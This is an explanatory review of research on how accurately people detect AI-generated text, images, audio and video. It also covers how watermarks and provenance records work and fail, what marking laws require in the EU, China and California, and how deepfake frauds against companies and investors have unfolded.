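To count as above chance, accuracy must reach 56% in a study with 294 participants and 85% in a study with eight. With two participants the threshold is above 100%, so no result could count. For this reason, a study in which two raters of applications to a physical therapy course recognised 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements does not count as above chance. Ten of the text studies had 20 readers or fewer, while the voice studies had 36, 50 and 294 listeners.

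In three larger studies, with 151 to 600 participants, people judging restaurant reviews, social media posts and a mixture of other texts also did about as well as guessing, so small samples don't explain all the poor results on text.

### Testing several media in one study

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) allows a fairer comparison because it used the same procedure for every medium. The researchers recruited 3,002 people in 2022 and randomly assigned each of them to audio, images or text. Participants rated 30 or 32 items, half of them synthetic. The table shows average accuracy for the 2,609 people whose answers passed the quality checks.

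| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| Images | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |

Audio was the easiest medium to judge only in Germany, where the synthetic voices sounded more robotic and noisier than those in the other languages. In the United States and China, text was the easiest by about a point. Images, all of them faces, were the hardest in every country.

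*As Good As A Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell AI-generated images, speech and video from real ones, but did not test text. In one survey, 663 people judged 96 images, and 604 of them also judged 48 clips of speech, silent video or video with sound. In a second survey, another 614 people judged only clips. Participants in both surveys scrolled through the items as they would through a news feed, with reminders to keep to their usual browsing speed. Average accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for speech and 54.5% for video with sound.

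These differences are small, but the effect of sound was measured in a well-controlled comparison. One survey showed thirty clips without sound and the other showed the same clips with it, and sound raised accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9%. The fakes among these clips combined synthetic video with genuine speech, so the useful clue was probably a poor match between voice and face. People were right about 55.3% of speech clips in languages they knew and 52.3% of those in foreign languages.

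Both studies used synthetic items from 2022 or earlier. In the later LOKI and Omni-Fake tests, people did best on video and much worse on audio, whereas audio ranked first in the pooled results above. Because the ranking changes so much between tests, it probably reflects which fakes the researchers chose.

### Voices

Studies of recent voice clones also disagree. Barrington and colleagues, as described in Ramos's review, tested 294 listeners and concluded that people are poorly equipped to identify clones, even though the listeners did better than chance. Lavan and colleagues tested 50 British listeners and found that people cannot accurately distinguish clones from real recordings under certain conditions. But in a third study, 36 Korean listeners were correct about 75% of the time.

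Listeners can also mistake a cloned voice for the real person's. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) reports that listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues did so about 80% of the time. This matters more in an impersonation, because nobody has asked the victim to consider whether the speech is synthetic.

None of the 30 studies that Ramos reviewed tested generated music. The voice results do not apply to songs, because the listener has no familiar speaker for comparison and songs usually contain instruments as well as a voice.

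### Text and experienced readers

Professional experience with a kind of writing doesn't guarantee that someone can recognise AI versions of it. In the studies Ramos reviewed, trainee teachers were 49.9% accurate on school essays. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Seventeen readers of medical school applications were 56% accurate on personal statements, far less accurate than the two raters of physical therapy applications. Those two may have been unusually skilled, or the AI statements in their test may have been unusually easy to recognise.

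Experience with language models seems to help more. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) had such people label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority verdict of five readers with no special training was wrong about only one article. Taking a majority makes the result look better than any one reader's would. If five readers were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 99% of the time. But voting would not help five people who were guessing, so these readers must have been able to detect some difference.

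In one study in Ramos's review, 21 women chatted with a person or a chatbot. Those told beforehand that their partner might be an AI were about 85% accurate at telling which it was, compared with about 52% for those not told. The group was small, but the result suggests that laboratory tests overestimate how well people detect AI in daily life, because almost every test warns people that some items are fake.

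### Images

Whether people can spot a synthetic image can depend more on the generator than on anything else. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested people on the kind of photographs submitted in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each of 200 real photographs, and six image generators made a matching picture from each description. The 136 participants, who did not need forensic training to take part, each judged ten real and ten synthetic images.

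Participants were 64.8% accurate overall. They recognised 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues describe the last two results as indistinguishable from chance. But participants called fewer of the real photographs synthetic (36%), so they were somewhat more suspicious of even the best fakes than of real photographs. These rates give a d′ of about 0.3 for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 1.8 for Qwen-Image-Plus.

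Four general-purpose models from 2025 did not flag any real photographs as fake, but on average they caught only 6% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Their errors correlated little with people's, so a human reviewer could catch some fakes that these models miss.

How researchers choose the fakes also affects how well people detect them. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, generated several Midjourney pictures of people for each description and kept the most realistic. The 165 visitors to his website were 54% accurate, with a d′ of about 0.2. In the portrait study that compared people with general-purpose models, human participants had a d′ of about 2.1. Both tests used pictures of people, so the medium cannot explain such a large difference.

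Looking longer helps only up to a point. Pavão's participants averaged about seven seconds per image, and those who took longer tended to do better. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people were 72% accurate on their fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 61% accurate on the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. A few extra seconds may reveal a fault, but a very slow answer often means the person cannot find one.

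### Faces that look too real

Synthetic faces can look more real than photographs of real people. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes a study in which 126 adults rated 40 real and 40 AI-generated faces while researchers scanned their brains. Both younger and older participants rated the AI faces as more real, and the effect was stronger among the older ones.

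The 2022 survey by Frank and colleagues also found that participants in two of its three countries rated synthetic faces as human more often than real ones. Americans rated 78% of synthetic faces and 74% of real ones as human, and Germans rated 79% and 71%. Chinese participants rated 61% of each as human.

If people saw no difference, they would rate real and synthetic faces equally, so a consistent preference for the synthetic ones means that people notice a difference but misinterpret it. Natalie Ebner, who led the Florida study, suggests that generated faces resemble an average of many real ones, and people find average faces familiar and pleasing. Her team also found that participants viewing synthetic faces had less activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that helps people notice suspicious information. Scans alone cannot show whether the lower activity causes the mistake.

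People judge images of other subjects somewhat more accurately than images of faces. In the survey by Cooke and colleagues, people were 46.6% accurate on faces, 49.9% on food, 51.7% on animals and 54.7% on landscapes. A study that tests only faces therefore probably underestimates how well people judge images in general.

### Video and the first-frame puzzle

People do only slightly better than guessing on recent generated video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants recognised 61.5% of the fakes and 63.5% of the real clips. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.66, where 0 is chance. In Liang and colleagues' study of crisis videos, reviewers could also answer "uncertain". They were right in 60.3% of judgements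 on generated clips and 71.9% of those on real ones.

Studies disagree about whether people more easily recognise AI-generated clips animated from a still picture or those made from a written description alone. Sarfraz and colleagues asked 87 people to judge 36 silent clips of films, historical scenes and nature, and the animated stills were by far the easiest fakes to recognise. In the DF26 test by Shykula and colleagues, animated stills were harder to recognise than clips made from text alone for two of the three generators, and about equally hard for the third.

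| Study and generator | Fakes recognised, made from text | Fakes recognised, made from a still picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues: Veo 3 for text, LTX Video for stills | 43% | 79% |
| DF26: LTX 2.3 | 45% | 25% |
| DF26: Wan 2.2 | 52% | 34% |
| DF26: HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 43% | 46% |

Sarfraz and colleagues used a different model for each method, so their result may only mean that LTX Video made less convincing clips than Veo 3. They also tested only six clips per method, so one or two bad clips could have changed the average a lot. Shykula and colleagues used the same generator for both methods, which makes their comparison more informative.

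The clips also differed in content and length. Each DF26 clip shows one person speaking for five seconds, and its real first frame supplies a convincing face and room. The clips in the other study lasted 8 to 12 seconds, which gives a generator more time to drift from its starting picture.

A third study shows that a generated video can be unconvincing even when its first frame is real. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Veo 3.1 to generate videos from real first frames of physical events such as pouring and falling. Forty people watched each five-second clip twice before answering and were 78.4% accurate.

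Eye tracking suggests why a second viewing might help. On the first viewing, people mostly looked where a computer model predicted that movement and contrast would draw the eye. On the second, they looked at less obvious places. In one clip, the water level stays the same while a dispenser pours out juice, and viewers paid more attention to it the second time. Shi and colleagues did not test anyone after a single viewing, so their study does not show how much of the accuracy came from watching twice.

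### How much do practice and training help?

Aids such as training, feedback, help from AI, and "caricatures" that exaggerate a fake's faults raise accuracy moderately. In the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, average accuracy with aids was 65%, with an interval of 55% to 74%. The aids helped most with video.

The course for intelligence analysts raised d′ for images by 0.36. That gain would raise accuracy from about 63% to 70% for someone who starts at the average d′ in the video study by Xue and colleagues and has no bias towards either answer.

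People remain unreliable at telling real videos from deepfakes even after being told the answers. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos with sound from each of two older deepfake collections. Participants learned after each answer whether the video was real, then judged the same videos again, so someone who remembered every answer would have scored 100% the second time. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other.

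The gain was small even though participants changed 27.6% of their answers on the first collection. About 16% of all answers went from wrong to right, but 11% went from right to wrong, although participants had already seen the correct answer. Nearly all the improvement came from catching more fakes, while the share of real videos that people wrongly judged fake stayed about the same.

Hashmi and colleagues did not test participants on new videos or retest them later, so their results do not show whether people learned a lasting skill. Practice may help even less when people are not told the correct answers. In the study by Tan and colleagues, accuracy was 63.2% on the first five images and 64.2% on the last five.

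Lessons about particular faults can also go out of date, as advice to look for garbled lettering has.

The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI helps people detect its output. Cooke and colleagues found that people who said they knew nothing about deepfakes were almost as accurate (51.1%) as those who said they knew a lot (51.9%). In the newer video study, people who reported using AI more often performed better. Regular use may give people practice that they don't get from reading about deepfakes.

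### Can online communities do better?

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures and clips and ask others whether they are AI-generated. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, which reveals it after 12 hours along with a summary of the community's opinion. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared the community's opinion with the poster's answer for 285 posts. The community was right about 72.3% of them. Answering "real" every time would have been right for 58%.

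The community's accuracy hardly varied by type of content. Calculated from the error counts, it was about 72% for photographs, 75% for video and 76% for digital art, though there were only 44 videos and 38 pieces of art. Elmas excluded audio because there were too few verified posts.

It is hard to say how much the discussion helped, because Elmas did not test individual members on the same posts. People who post a challenge may also choose unusually deceptive items. Forum members read each other's comments before answering, so one persuasive but mistaken comment can mislead more of them than if they voted separately.

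Discussion seems to draw attention to better evidence. About 70% of the comments that gave reasons mentioned visible or audible features, such as odd hands or lighting, and only 4% traced the item to its source. Tracing the source was 4.3 times as common in the bot's summaries of the discussions. One person who finds the original photograph can settle the question for everyone, even if nobody can see a fault in the picture.

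### Wrongly rejecting genuine items

The table compares the share of fakes that people caught with the share of genuine items they mistook for fakes. The d′ values come from group totals, so they can differ slightly from the average of participants' individual values.

| Study | Content | Genuine items called AI | Fakes caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Images, speech and video from before 2023 | 35% | 39% | 0.1 |
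| Pavão | Hand-picked pictures of people | 44% | 52% | 0.2 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video | 36% | 57% | 0.5 |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent video | 37% | 62% | 0.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs of evidence | 36% | 65% | 0.8 |
| Elmas (community verdicts) | Photographs, video and digital art | 33% | 80% | 1.3 |

In five of the six studies, people wrongly rejected 33% to 37% of the genuine items, but the share of fakes they caught varied much more between studies. The tests are too different to show a trend over time, but they do show that people often mistake genuine content of several kinds for fake.

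In Cooke and colleagues' older test, people mostly answered "real". In the two newer studies by Xue and Tan and their colleagues, answers were close to evenly split. Sarfraz and colleagues report a bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but their figures do not support this. Participants called 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips AI-generated, so "AI-generated" made up less than half of all answers.

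The Reddit forum provides better evidence of growing suspicion because Elmas followed one community for about a year. The odds of members mistaking a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. Their accuracy on AI items tended to improve, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They seem to have become more inclined to answer "AI" without getting better at telling the difference.

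People are more suspicious of some subjects than others. Tan and colleagues found that participants called 51% of real receipts synthetic, but only 28% of real photographs of product defects. Participants also caught 71% of the fake receipts, so some of this suspicion was useful.

When fakes are rare, most of what people flag as fake is real, just as with detection software. If one in a hundred submitted photographs were synthetic and reviewers did as well as these participants, only about 2% of the photographs they rejected would be fake. Reviewers would probably be less suspicious than people taking a test, so they would also miss more fakes.

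### Overconfidence

People are often too sure of their verdicts, though the degree varies between studies. In Hashmi and colleagues' study, participants' confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' study, the average confidence rating corresponded to about 85% certainty, but people were right only 65% of the time. Their confidence was still informative, since accuracy reached 82% when they said they were completely certain.

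On average, participants in the video study by Xue and colleagues predicted that they would score 61.9%, and they actually scored 62.5%. They were less accurate about how they compared with others, placing themselves nearly 13 percentile points too high.

That average also hides large individual errors. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Luck explains part of this pattern. With only 18 clips each, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual standard deviation was 14. Many people in the lowest-scoring quarter were therefore probably unlucky as well as overconfident.

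Overconfidence may affect what people share. In a survey by Xue and colleagues, participants who were too certain of their individual verdicts were more likely to call clips human-made. They were also more willing to share clips they believed were human-made and less willing to share those they believed were AI-generated. The researchers measured intentions and asked people to judge each clip first, so the link might be weaker when someone is scrolling through a feed and never considers whether a video is real.

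## Do watermarks and provenance records work equally well in every medium?

Both work better for pictures and recordings than for text. A watermark in a picture or recording can carry an identifying code and usually survives ordinary compression. A text watermark usually shows only that a particular company's model was probably involved, and it becomes harder to detect as people edit the wording. Signed provenance records can accompany files but not plain text. In every medium, someone can avoid both kinds of mark by using a downloadable model that adds neither.

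### Text: a pattern in the choice of words

A simple text watermark uses a secret key and the previous few words to split the vocabulary in half at each position, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a word from one half. The split changes from one position to the next, so readers see no consistent preference. Someone with the key can work out the favoured half at every position and count how often the text used it.

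Text written without the key should use favoured words about half the time. In n words, the expected number is n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 200 words, that means 100 favoured words with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 140 favoured words is

(140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. A 50-word text with the same share of favoured words is only 2.8 standard deviations above, and chance alone would produce one about once in 300.

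According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally picks among suitable words at random. SynthID-Text derives that randomness from the key and the preceding words, rather than favouring half the vocabulary.

A stripped-down version shows how this leaves a trace. The model draws two candidates for the next word, using its normal probabilities. The key gives every word a score of 0 or 1 at that position, and the candidate with the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. Averaged over many positions, each word is still chosen as often as before. But when the candidates are different words, the winner has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half. The overall chance is

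½ + ¼ × (probability that the candidates differ)

If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the candidates differ half the time and the chance is 62.5%. If only one word fits, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the chance stays at 50% and the word carries no watermark. Factual passages and computer code therefore contain less watermark than a story. The full method runs many such rounds for each word, which gathers more evidence.

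Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's replies to users and found no statistically significant change in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though some critics worry that watermarks make writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The code therefore requires watermarks only in texts longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

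### What editing does to a text watermark

Copying and pasting leaves the watermark intact. Editing weakens it more than the number of changed words suggests, because a changed word also disrupts the check on the words that follow. Suppose the check on each word depends on the four before it, and someone replaces one word in ten at random. A word still counts as evidence only if it and those four are unchanged, and the probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The number of favoured words in the 200-word text would then fall from 140 to about 124, which is 3.3 standard deviations above chance.

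Replacing one word in four would reduce this to 1.3, too low to distinguish from chance. A text ten times as long would still score 4.2 after the same editing, so a watermark can remain detectable in an edited report but not in an edited email.

Anthropic also expects some of the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Neither that article nor Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives detection rates, so it is hard to say how much editing the mark can survive in practice.

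The mark shows who chose the words, regardless of who had the ideas. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. If another program translates an essay by Claude, the mark may disappear. If Claude only proofreads a person's draft, the draft may contain too few of Claude's words to show a mark.

### Images, audio and video: a faint added pattern

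For the other media, developers usually train two neural networks together. An encoder hides a string of bits in an item by adding a faint pattern to its pixels or sound samples. The decoder learns to recover the bits, even from compressed or resized copies. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which marks a finished picture and so works with any image generator. In video, the decoder can combine its readings from all the frames.

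*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tests only openly available watermarks for images, audio and video, so it leaves out SynthID. The table shows results for four of them after compression typical of each medium (JPEG, MP3 or H.264).

| Medium and method | Bits of information | Bits read correctly | Items with the whole code recovered |
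|---|---|---|---|
| Images, PixelSeal | 256 | 98.8% | 32% |
| Images, TrustMark-Q | 61 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Audio, AudioSeal | 16 | 99.7% | 98% |
| Video, PixelSeal (stronger setting) | 256 | 99.9% | 5 of 6 |

Despite PixelSeal's low score of 32%, every compressed image passed a test for whether it carried a company's mark. The company already knows which code to look for, so it needs only 167 of the 256 bits to match, which a random string would achieve less than once in a million. This is the same kind of test as counting favoured words. Recovering the whole code matters when each item has a different one, for example to look up who made it. TrustMark recovers the whole code by adding 35 bits for error correction.

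Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 different codes, too few to give every recording in a large archive its own. A perfect match would also occur by chance once in 65,536 attempts, so AudioSeal has a separate detector that checks whether any mark is present. Some audio methods carry more bits, such as SilentCipher with 40. Claude's text watermark carries no information about the user or the chat, so it cannot identify an individual document.

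### Cropping, phone lines and re-recording

Image watermarks survived compression, resizing, blur and brightness changes better than cropping. When Kazempourradi and colleagues kept only the middle quarter of each image, the watermarking method TrustMark read its bits no better than chance. PixelSeal still read 83% of its bits correctly, and WAM, which looks for the mark in each part of the picture, read 96%.

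Whether an audio watermark survives a phone call can depend on which frequencies it uses. One version of AudioSeal puts most of its signal between about 4 and 6 kilohertz. Converting the audio to a sample rate typical of older phone lines removes those frequencies, and the watermark could then be read no better than chance. The standard version uses lower frequencies and kept 99.9% of its bits.

Video watermarks held up well to compression, although current passive detectors are weakest on generated video. At default settings, each of the two leading methods recovered fewer than 95% of the bits on one clip, but every clip still passed the known-code test. A stronger setting fixed the low readings but reduced picture quality somewhat. Increasing the strength further did not help, because compression damaged the stronger pattern too. The test used only six 2.5-second clips, so it is weak evidence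 of how the two methods rank.

In a harsher test, the team put marked images through 35 changes, including rotation, added captions and a simulated photograph of the picture. The watermark, a fingerprint or both identified 69% of the copies. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the content and looked up in a database, so it needs no mark. Fingerprints identified more of the altered audio than watermarks did. Watermarks did better on video, but their test there was easier because it involved matching a known code.

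Deliberate removal is a greater threat to watermarks than accidental damage. Kazempourradi and colleagues review earlier research which proved that a class of attacks can remove invisible watermarks from a picture's pixels by rebuilding the picture.

### False alarms

A watermark is strong evidence only if the software that reads it has a strict rule for what counts as a match. TrustMark's detector reports a mark whenever error correction can turn the bits into any valid code, and random bits sometimes come close enough. When it was tested on four versions of each unmarked image, it falsely reported a mark in at least one version for 6% to 15% of the images, depending on the TrustMark variant. Checking for one expected code produced no false matches.

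These samples are too small to confirm very low error rates. AudioSeal's detector flagged none of 46 unmarked clips, which is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 7.7%. The one-in-a-million rate for longer codes is calculated by assuming that unmarked content gives random bits. The test results fit that assumption but don't prove it.

### Signed records and why plain text cannot carry them

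The main standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026), the program that makes or edits a file adds statements about what it did, and the issuer signs them. The record also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches, and if someone changes the statements, the signature is no longer valid.

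A valid record can describe a file's whole history, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without a record, and a platform that resizes or compresses uploads may strip the record or leave one that no longer matches the file. C2PA lets software use a watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy of the lost record.

Some platforms use provenance records when uploads still carry them. TikTok announced in 2024 that it would read C2PA records and label those uploads. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EU rules do not require platforms that only distribute other people's content to label it, although the European Commission strongly encourages them to help.

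A PDF can hold signed metadata, but copying a paragraph from it copies only the characters. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the EU code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text for this reason, while images, audio and video usually need both a watermark and signed metadata. Rewriting a text can therefore remove its only mark, while a picture that loses its metadata in a screenshot may still have its watermark.

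Access to detectors also differs. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check files for a Claude provenance record. Anthropic's text watermark detector is open only to approved organisations, including regulators, news media, schools and fact-checkers, and to some business customers.

### Downloadable models and missing marks

When a watermark is added after generation, someone who runs a downloadable model can skip that step. Developers can instead build the watermark into the model. Stable Signature, for example, retrains the part of an image model that produces the final picture so that every image carries a mark. A user with the model's files could still replace or retrain that part.

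A missing mark is stronger evidence that an item is real when more synthetic items carry marks. Suppose half of a set of pictures are synthetic and 80% of those carry a readable mark. An unmarked picture would then have a one-in-six chance of being synthetic, down from one in two. The share with marks would probably be much lower among pictures made to deceive, so a checker would learn almost nothing from a missing mark.

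### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union, China and California all require AI companies to mark synthetic content, but they treat text differently.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
| Start of marking duty | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
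| Hidden marks | Machine-readable mark; the code specifies watermarks and signed metadata | Information in the file's metadata; watermarks encouraged | Details of the provider, system and time of creation |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some published text | Content that could confuse or mislead the public | Providers must offer users the option |
| Platforms | No general duty under these rules | Must check uploads and label AI content | Must show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |

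Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says that no current technology meets all four criteria. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

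The EU's code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the law. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission's list. They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as Black Forest Labs and Mistral, which publish downloadable models. xAI, ElevenLabs, Alibaba and MiniMax are not on the list. The law still applies to them if they offer AI systems in the EU, but they have to show compliance in another way.

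Signatories must provide a way to detect their marks and make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Until then, a fact-checker may have to try one company's detector after another, and each one adds its own false alarms.

Several exceptions in the EU rules mainly affect text. Providers don't have to mark translations, source code, short outputs or minor corrections, but Faegre Drinker, another law firm, notes that summaries and substantial rewrites still need marks. Organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must label it unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Human review does not remove the duty to label deepfake images, audio or video.

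The EU rules also leave a gap for downloadable models. According to Reed Smith, Article 50 applies to a complete open-source AI system but not to a model published on its own, which counts as a component. Anyone who builds a system from the model and offers it to others must comply. Someone who generates a fake at home is unlikely to add a mark voluntarily.

China's labelling measures place more responsibility on platforms. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell users that the item is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader says the item is synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only traces of generation, it labels the item as suspected. This last label relies on passive detection, so its errors will depend on the medium.

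California's AI Transparency Act covers providers with more than a million monthly users and requires them to offer a free detection tool. It does not apply to text. Under a 2025 amendment, from 1 January 2027, sites that host generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required hidden disclosures. This could make such image, audio and video generators harder to find, but it will not affect copies people have already downloaded.

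## Which media do fraudsters use, and did detection matter?

Large frauds usually combine several media. Scammers often make the request by text message, then use a cloned voice or a video call to make it believable. Where victims or police have explained how such a fraud was discovered, someone had become suspicious or checked with the real organisation, and no detector was involved. Losses seem to depend more on how much money the victim controls and how the scammers apply pressure than on how detectable the medium is.

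### Fake executives

| Case | Media | Loss | What the victim relied on | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | Phone calls | €220,000 | The boss's accent and manner | Victim refused a further payment |
| Arup, 2024 | Message, then video call | About $25 million | Familiar colleagues on the call | Employee checked with head office after paying |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Messages, then phone call | None | – | Caller could not answer a personal question |
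| Multinational in Singapore, 2025 | Messages, then video call | $499,000, later recovered | Executives on the call | Victim became suspicious of a second request |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Message, phone call, forged documents | €95 million | A supposed lawyer's confirmation | Over half the money recovered |
| US indictment, 2024–2026 | Calls with a cloned voice or image | Over $129 million | The chief executive, then supposed lawyers | Three arrests |

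The *Wall Street Journal* based its report of the 2019 case on an account from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The head of the British firm thought he was talking to his boss at the German parent company when the caller asked him to pay a Hungarian supplier within an hour. The caller later rang again to ask for more, but by then a promised refund had failed to arrive and the call came from an Austrian number, so he did not pay. The insurer believed that software had produced the voice, but without a public recording, outsiders can't rule out a good human impression.

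CNN reported in 2024 that a Hong Kong employee of Arup, a British engineering company, first suspected phishing because a message he received mentioned a secret transaction. He changed his mind after a video call in which every other participant was fake, and made 15 transfers. Hong Kong police said the scammers had prepared the footage in advance, so they did not need software that could respond live.

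The Fideuram loss was nearly four times as large, and the reports mention no video call. Fideuram is the private-banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. In February 2026, its chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers to save a deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Someone claiming to be a partner at a major law firm then confirmed the request by phone. Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026) reports that about €36 million is still missing. Amoussou's *Une banque victime d'une escroquerie à l'IA de 95 millions d'euros* (2026) reports that the scammers used forged documents and a cloned voice as well as the messages.

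The chairman then told his finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). The finance staff therefore received a genuine instruction, and even a perfect detector on their computers would not have flagged it.

US prosecutors describe almost the same sequence in an indictment they unsealed in November 2026. A caller using a chief executive's cloned voice or image asked an employee for help with a confidential transaction, then referred the employee to scammers posing as lawyers at a large international firm. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists losses for six victims, from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The scammers often approached accounting departments, according to SecurityWeek's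 *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) says extradition requests are pending, so no court has yet tested these claims.

The indictment also shows why small differences in production cost hardly matter here. The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. If an automated ten-minute call cost about 50 cents and one in 10,000 succeeded, the scammers would spend about $5,000 per victim. The smallest of the six listed losses was over 500 times that amount.

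### Invented endorsements

Other scammers use public figures to reach many people at once. On 26 February 2026, the Bank of Italy warned of fake articles, images and videos in which its governor, Fabio Panetta, appeared on well-known television programmes and sometimes endorsed investments. The bank filed a complaint with the judicial authorities, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1429*. The entry doesn't include a loss figure. Viewers who recognise both the governor and the programme have two reasons to trust such a clip.

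Scammers have used this idea repeatedly. OECD's *Deepfake Videos Impersonate Bank of Italy Governor for Fraud* (2024) records earlier fakes of Panetta. In 2026, scammers also impersonated the governors of the Bank of Greece (OECD, *AI-Generated Deepfake Scam Targets Greek Central Bank Governor*, 2026) and the Banque de France (OECD, *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used to Scam French Investors*, 2026). By August, the Central Bank of Malta's *Warning* (2026) had reported an increase in deepfakes of various governors, including its own.

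A central bank can recognise fakes of its governor without a detector, by asking the governor. Viewers sometimes have simple clues too. Central Banking's *Luxembourg governor becomes victim of deepfake attack* reports that German dialogue and unnatural mouth movements gave away a fake video advertising at least €7,000 a week in the name of Luxembourg's central bank. Reaching viewers before they invest is harder. To do so, a platform could check advertisements with a detector, though current video detectors are weak, or ask the bank whether it placed them.

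Video can also support a scam that starts as text. Stone (2026), in *Deepfake Crypto Scams*, describes a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. A woman who claimed to have texted the wrong number befriended her victims, then used an AI-generated face on video calls with them. She persuaded them to invest on a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police put the losses at more than $46 million, but it is impossible to say how much less the victims would have lost if the ring had relied on its months of messages alone.

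### Text scams

Experiments can measure the effect of text on its own. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. In the group sent generic spam, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for personalised emails that AI had researched and written, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. Each group had only about 25 people, so the similar results for AI and human experts are imprecise, but both clearly beat generic spam. The spam was not personalised, so the experiment does not show that AI wording is more persuasive than human wording, and AI mainly made personalised emails cheaper to produce.

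A later test had a much lower click rate. Reuters and Heiding sent chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older Americans in 2025, and about 11% clicked, though a click doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. The two tests used different volunteers and messages, so their results don't show a trend.

Romance and investment scams worked before chatbots existed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles internet crime complaints, says that organised groups in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams using trafficked people as forced labour. These scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Language models let scammers hold thousands of varied conversations at once, but even a perfect text detector would not stop a group that went back to human writers.

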